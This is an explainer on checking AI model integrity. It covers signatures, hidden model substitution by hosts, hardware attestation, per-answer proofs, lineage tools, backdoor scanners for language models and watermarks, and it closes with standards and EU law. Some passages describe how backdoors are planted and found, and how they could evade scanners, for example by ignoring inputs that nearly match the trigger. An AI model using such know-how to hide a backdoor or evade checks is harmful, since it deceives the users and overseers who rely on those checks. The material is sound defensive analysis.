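In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published guidance for organisations that run models with public weights. Scovetta (2026) announced it in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. The companies advise users to confirm a model's origin with a signature before testing its behaviour, and to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk. Their reason, quoted by Help Net Security, is that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves".

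They don't dismiss behavioural tests, since they warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without changing its performance on ordinary tasks. In December, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for such tests that it developed with Microsoft and other partners, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*.

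### When the customer cannot see the model

An organisation can verify a model's signature only if it has the model's files. The customer of a hosted service doesn't have them, and a dishonest host can keep a correctly signed file while serving a different model.

Sharif lists this kind of silent substitution as a threat in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Under the draft, the host would sign each answer along with details of the model that produced it, which would give the customer evidence in a dispute. But a dishonest host could sign an answer from a cheaper model and name the original, unless something outside the host's control ties the signing key to the model.

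Hardware attestation can provide that tie. A processor with this feature contains a secret key that its operator cannot normally read. When a protected program starts, the processor computes a digest of it, called a measurement, and signs the measurement with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.

The company OPAQUE built its Weight Custody Manifest, released in September 2026, on this feature. The model's builder encrypts the weights before sending them to a customer or host. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the program that will run the model then has to obtain the decryption key:

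1. The program asks a key server for a challenge, a value that the server uses only once.
2. The processor, and the graphics card if the builder requires it, signs a statement that combines the challenge, the program's measurement and a temporary encryption key.
3. The server checks the signatures and certificates, and checks that the statement is fresh and that nobody has revoked the certificates.
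4. If everything meets the builder's conditions, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only this program can open. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The host can't replay an old statement because the challenge changes every time, whereas a dishonest customer could replay the answers to DeepAuth's fixed key samples.

The standard is a developer preview. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 graphics card and on separate AMD and Intel servers in commercial clouds. The public test suite has 91 checks, but they all use made-up evidence and skip the graphics card's signatures. Passing them shows that the protocol's logic works but doesn't show that a particular machine is secure. An attacker who extracts a processor's secret key can sign false statements that look genuine, and researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on such chips. A measurement taken at launch doesn't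 by itself reveal a bit that flips in memory later, so checksums such as RADAR's would still be useful.

Companies have also announced related systems. In August, OPAQUE (2026) announced TRACE, a common format for hardware-backed records of what software ran and under which policies. In October 2026, CoreWeave, a cloud company, announced attestation services that let a customer withhold decryption keys until the hardware provides valid evidence. It still planned to extend protection to data in use across processors and graphics cards. These are the companies' own announcements, so they don't show how well the systems resist attack.

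### A proof for each answer

A host can also prove mathematically which model produced an answer, so the customer doesn't have to trust the host's hardware. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare built a prototype that does this. The host first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that ties it to one model. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed model generated that answer.

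FlashProve was tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a language model with 400 billion parameters. Preparing the commitment, which covers roughly 16 million requests, takes about 39 minutes. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and a customer can check it in about 21 seconds on a single processor thread. To produce proofs, the host needs about 72 times as much graphics-card capacity as for ordinary use of the model.

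If the host had to prove only one answer in 100, its total computation would rise by about 70%. Suppose the host secretly used a cheaper model for 20% of its answers, and customers could choose which answers to challenge after receiving them. Ten random challenges would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>) of including at least one answer from the cheaper model. Model Equality Testing, which compares samples of text, almost never detected substitution at this rate in tests by Cai and colleagues.

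FlashProve is a prototype, and Anthropic doesn't promise that the published paper, the formally verified protocol and the working code match, so someone has to compare them by hand. The customer also has to know that the commitment belongs to the right model, and a proof won't detect a backdoor that the committed model already contained.

Black-box checks are useful where the host offers neither attestation nor proofs. They need no special hardware or cooperation from the host, and an hourly check with border inputs costs a few dollars a year. A customer could run them routinely and ask the host for stronger evidence after an alarm. They are better suited to detecting undeclared updates and careless configuration than deliberate fraud, because a dishonest host may recognise the test inputs.

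### Tracing descent and scanning for backdoors

An organisation that has a model's weights but no signature may at least want to know where the model came from. In April 2026 the networking and security company Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, a free tool for this purpose. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*, the tool first compares the architectures of two language models and, if that is inconclusive, computes five measures from their weights. One is the cosine similarity between corresponding weights, which is close to zero for models that different groups trained independently.

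Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models. The kit classified 107 of the 111 pairs correctly. Judging from the reported rates, it missed three related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair. Cisco attributes the errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers.

The kit recognised every fine-tuned and quantized model in the test as a relative of its original. A match is therefore useful for tracing descent, but it is weak evidence of whether a model has been tampered with. In a separate experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. If each change was as large as a typical weight and random in direction, the cosine similarity between the two versions would still be about 0.9999, and the kit would presumably report, correctly, that they are related.

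A backdoor scanner searches a model directly for backdoors and needs no clean copy. It could therefore find a backdoor that was in the model before the owner signed or marked it, which no comparison with an earlier version can do. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* announced research on such a scanner.

The method relies on language models' tendency to memorise the examples used to train a backdoor into them. The scanner samples text from the model, extracts suspicious phrases and tries each one as a possible trigger. According to The Hacker News, it looks for phrases that draw an unusual amount of the model's attention, make its output much less random, and often work even when partial or misspelled. The scanner returns a ranked list of candidates. It needs the model's files and works best on backdoors that always produce the same output.

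*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, which is a more variable output. It also warns that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger, which would remove one of the signs.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the sampling step on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it. At this rate, a scanner would need about 1,500 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one related sample. The test covers a single backdoor whose trigger is a way of talking, so the scanner may do much better on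 a fixed phrase.

It might also find an owner's watermark, since FPEdit's fingerprints resemble the backdoors that the scanner finds most easily.

The table grades each method by the most advanced stage that its published evidence supports.

| Method | Stage by December 2026 | Who can run the check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF signatures | In service | Anyone with the files and the signer's certificate or identity | A host that serves a different model |
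| Weight Custody Manifest | Tested by its maker | A key server, with suitable hardware at the host | False statements signed with a stolen hardware key |
| TRACE | Announced | Anyone who receives the record | False evidence from compromised hardware |
| FlashProve | Tested as a prototype | Customers of a host that produces proofs | A backdoor in the committed model |
| Model Provenance Kit | Released, tested by its maker | Anyone with the weights | Harmful changes to a related model |
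| Microsoft's scanner | Tested | Anyone with the weights | Triggers that vary |
| Border inputs | Tested on live services | Any customer whose service returns the first token | A host that recognises the prompts |
| Fragile watermarks | Tested in laboratories | Whoever holds the key or the trigger inputs | Faults older than the mark |
| Sensitive inputs for image classifiers | Tested in laboratories | Whoever holds the inputs and expected answers | A host that recognises the inputs |
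| Trapdoors | Tested in laboratories | Whoever runs the model | Attackers who avoid the trap |

### Standards and legal duties

MPAI published a technical specification for neural-network watermarking in 2026. It covers verifying that data has not been compromised, but allows for modified data that is still fit for its intended use. It also defines "algorithmic integrity" as getting the same tracing data from a modified network as from the original. This definition requires a mark to survive changes to the network, unlike a fragile watermark, which is designed to break when the network is modified.

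The tests in the MPAI specification measure how much a mark affects the network's performance, how well it withstands changes such as fine-tuning and pruning, and how much computing it requires. A perfect fragile mark would get the worst possible score for robustness. MPAI could test fragile marks by applying the same changes and counting how many the mark reveals, but the specification evaluates only three tracing methods, all for robustness, on image-processing networks. It also leaves out cryptographic tools, so it doesn't cover signatures.

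*Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), by the American research institute RAND, proposes 262 security controls to protect weights against organised criminals and insiders. The controls address 31 ways to attack a model's weights. RAND adapted them from a general catalogue by the US standards agency NIST and expects organisations to be able to introduce them within six to twelve months. RAND's summary doesn't mention embedded marks.

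Article 15 of the EU's AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as poisoned training data and adversarial examples. An owner could cite a fragile watermark or a trapdoor as one of these measures, but the article requires neither, and a signature or an access control could serve the same purpose. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law that took effect that month had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

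### Why embedded marks are harder to adopt

An owner can sign a model without changing it, but methods such as DeepAuth and NeuroPots can lower its accuracy. A company that competes on accuracy would need to see a clear benefit before using them.

Embedded marks also give the owner more secrets to manage than signing does. The owner has to protect watermark keys, trigger inputs or sensitive inputs and replace them after a leak, while a publisher who uses Sigstore doesn't have to store a signing key.

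Frequent updates multiply this work, because the owner has to renew the marks after each release. A publisher who signs models runs one command.

The evidence also comes mainly from image classifiers, while many of the models companies now distribute are language models. ResNet152, one of the larger networks in tests of sensitive inputs, has 58 million weights, and Llama 4 Maverick has nearly 7,000 times as many. A company wanting to use a fragile watermark at that scale would first have to measure for itself how often the mark breaks when nobody has tampered with the model.
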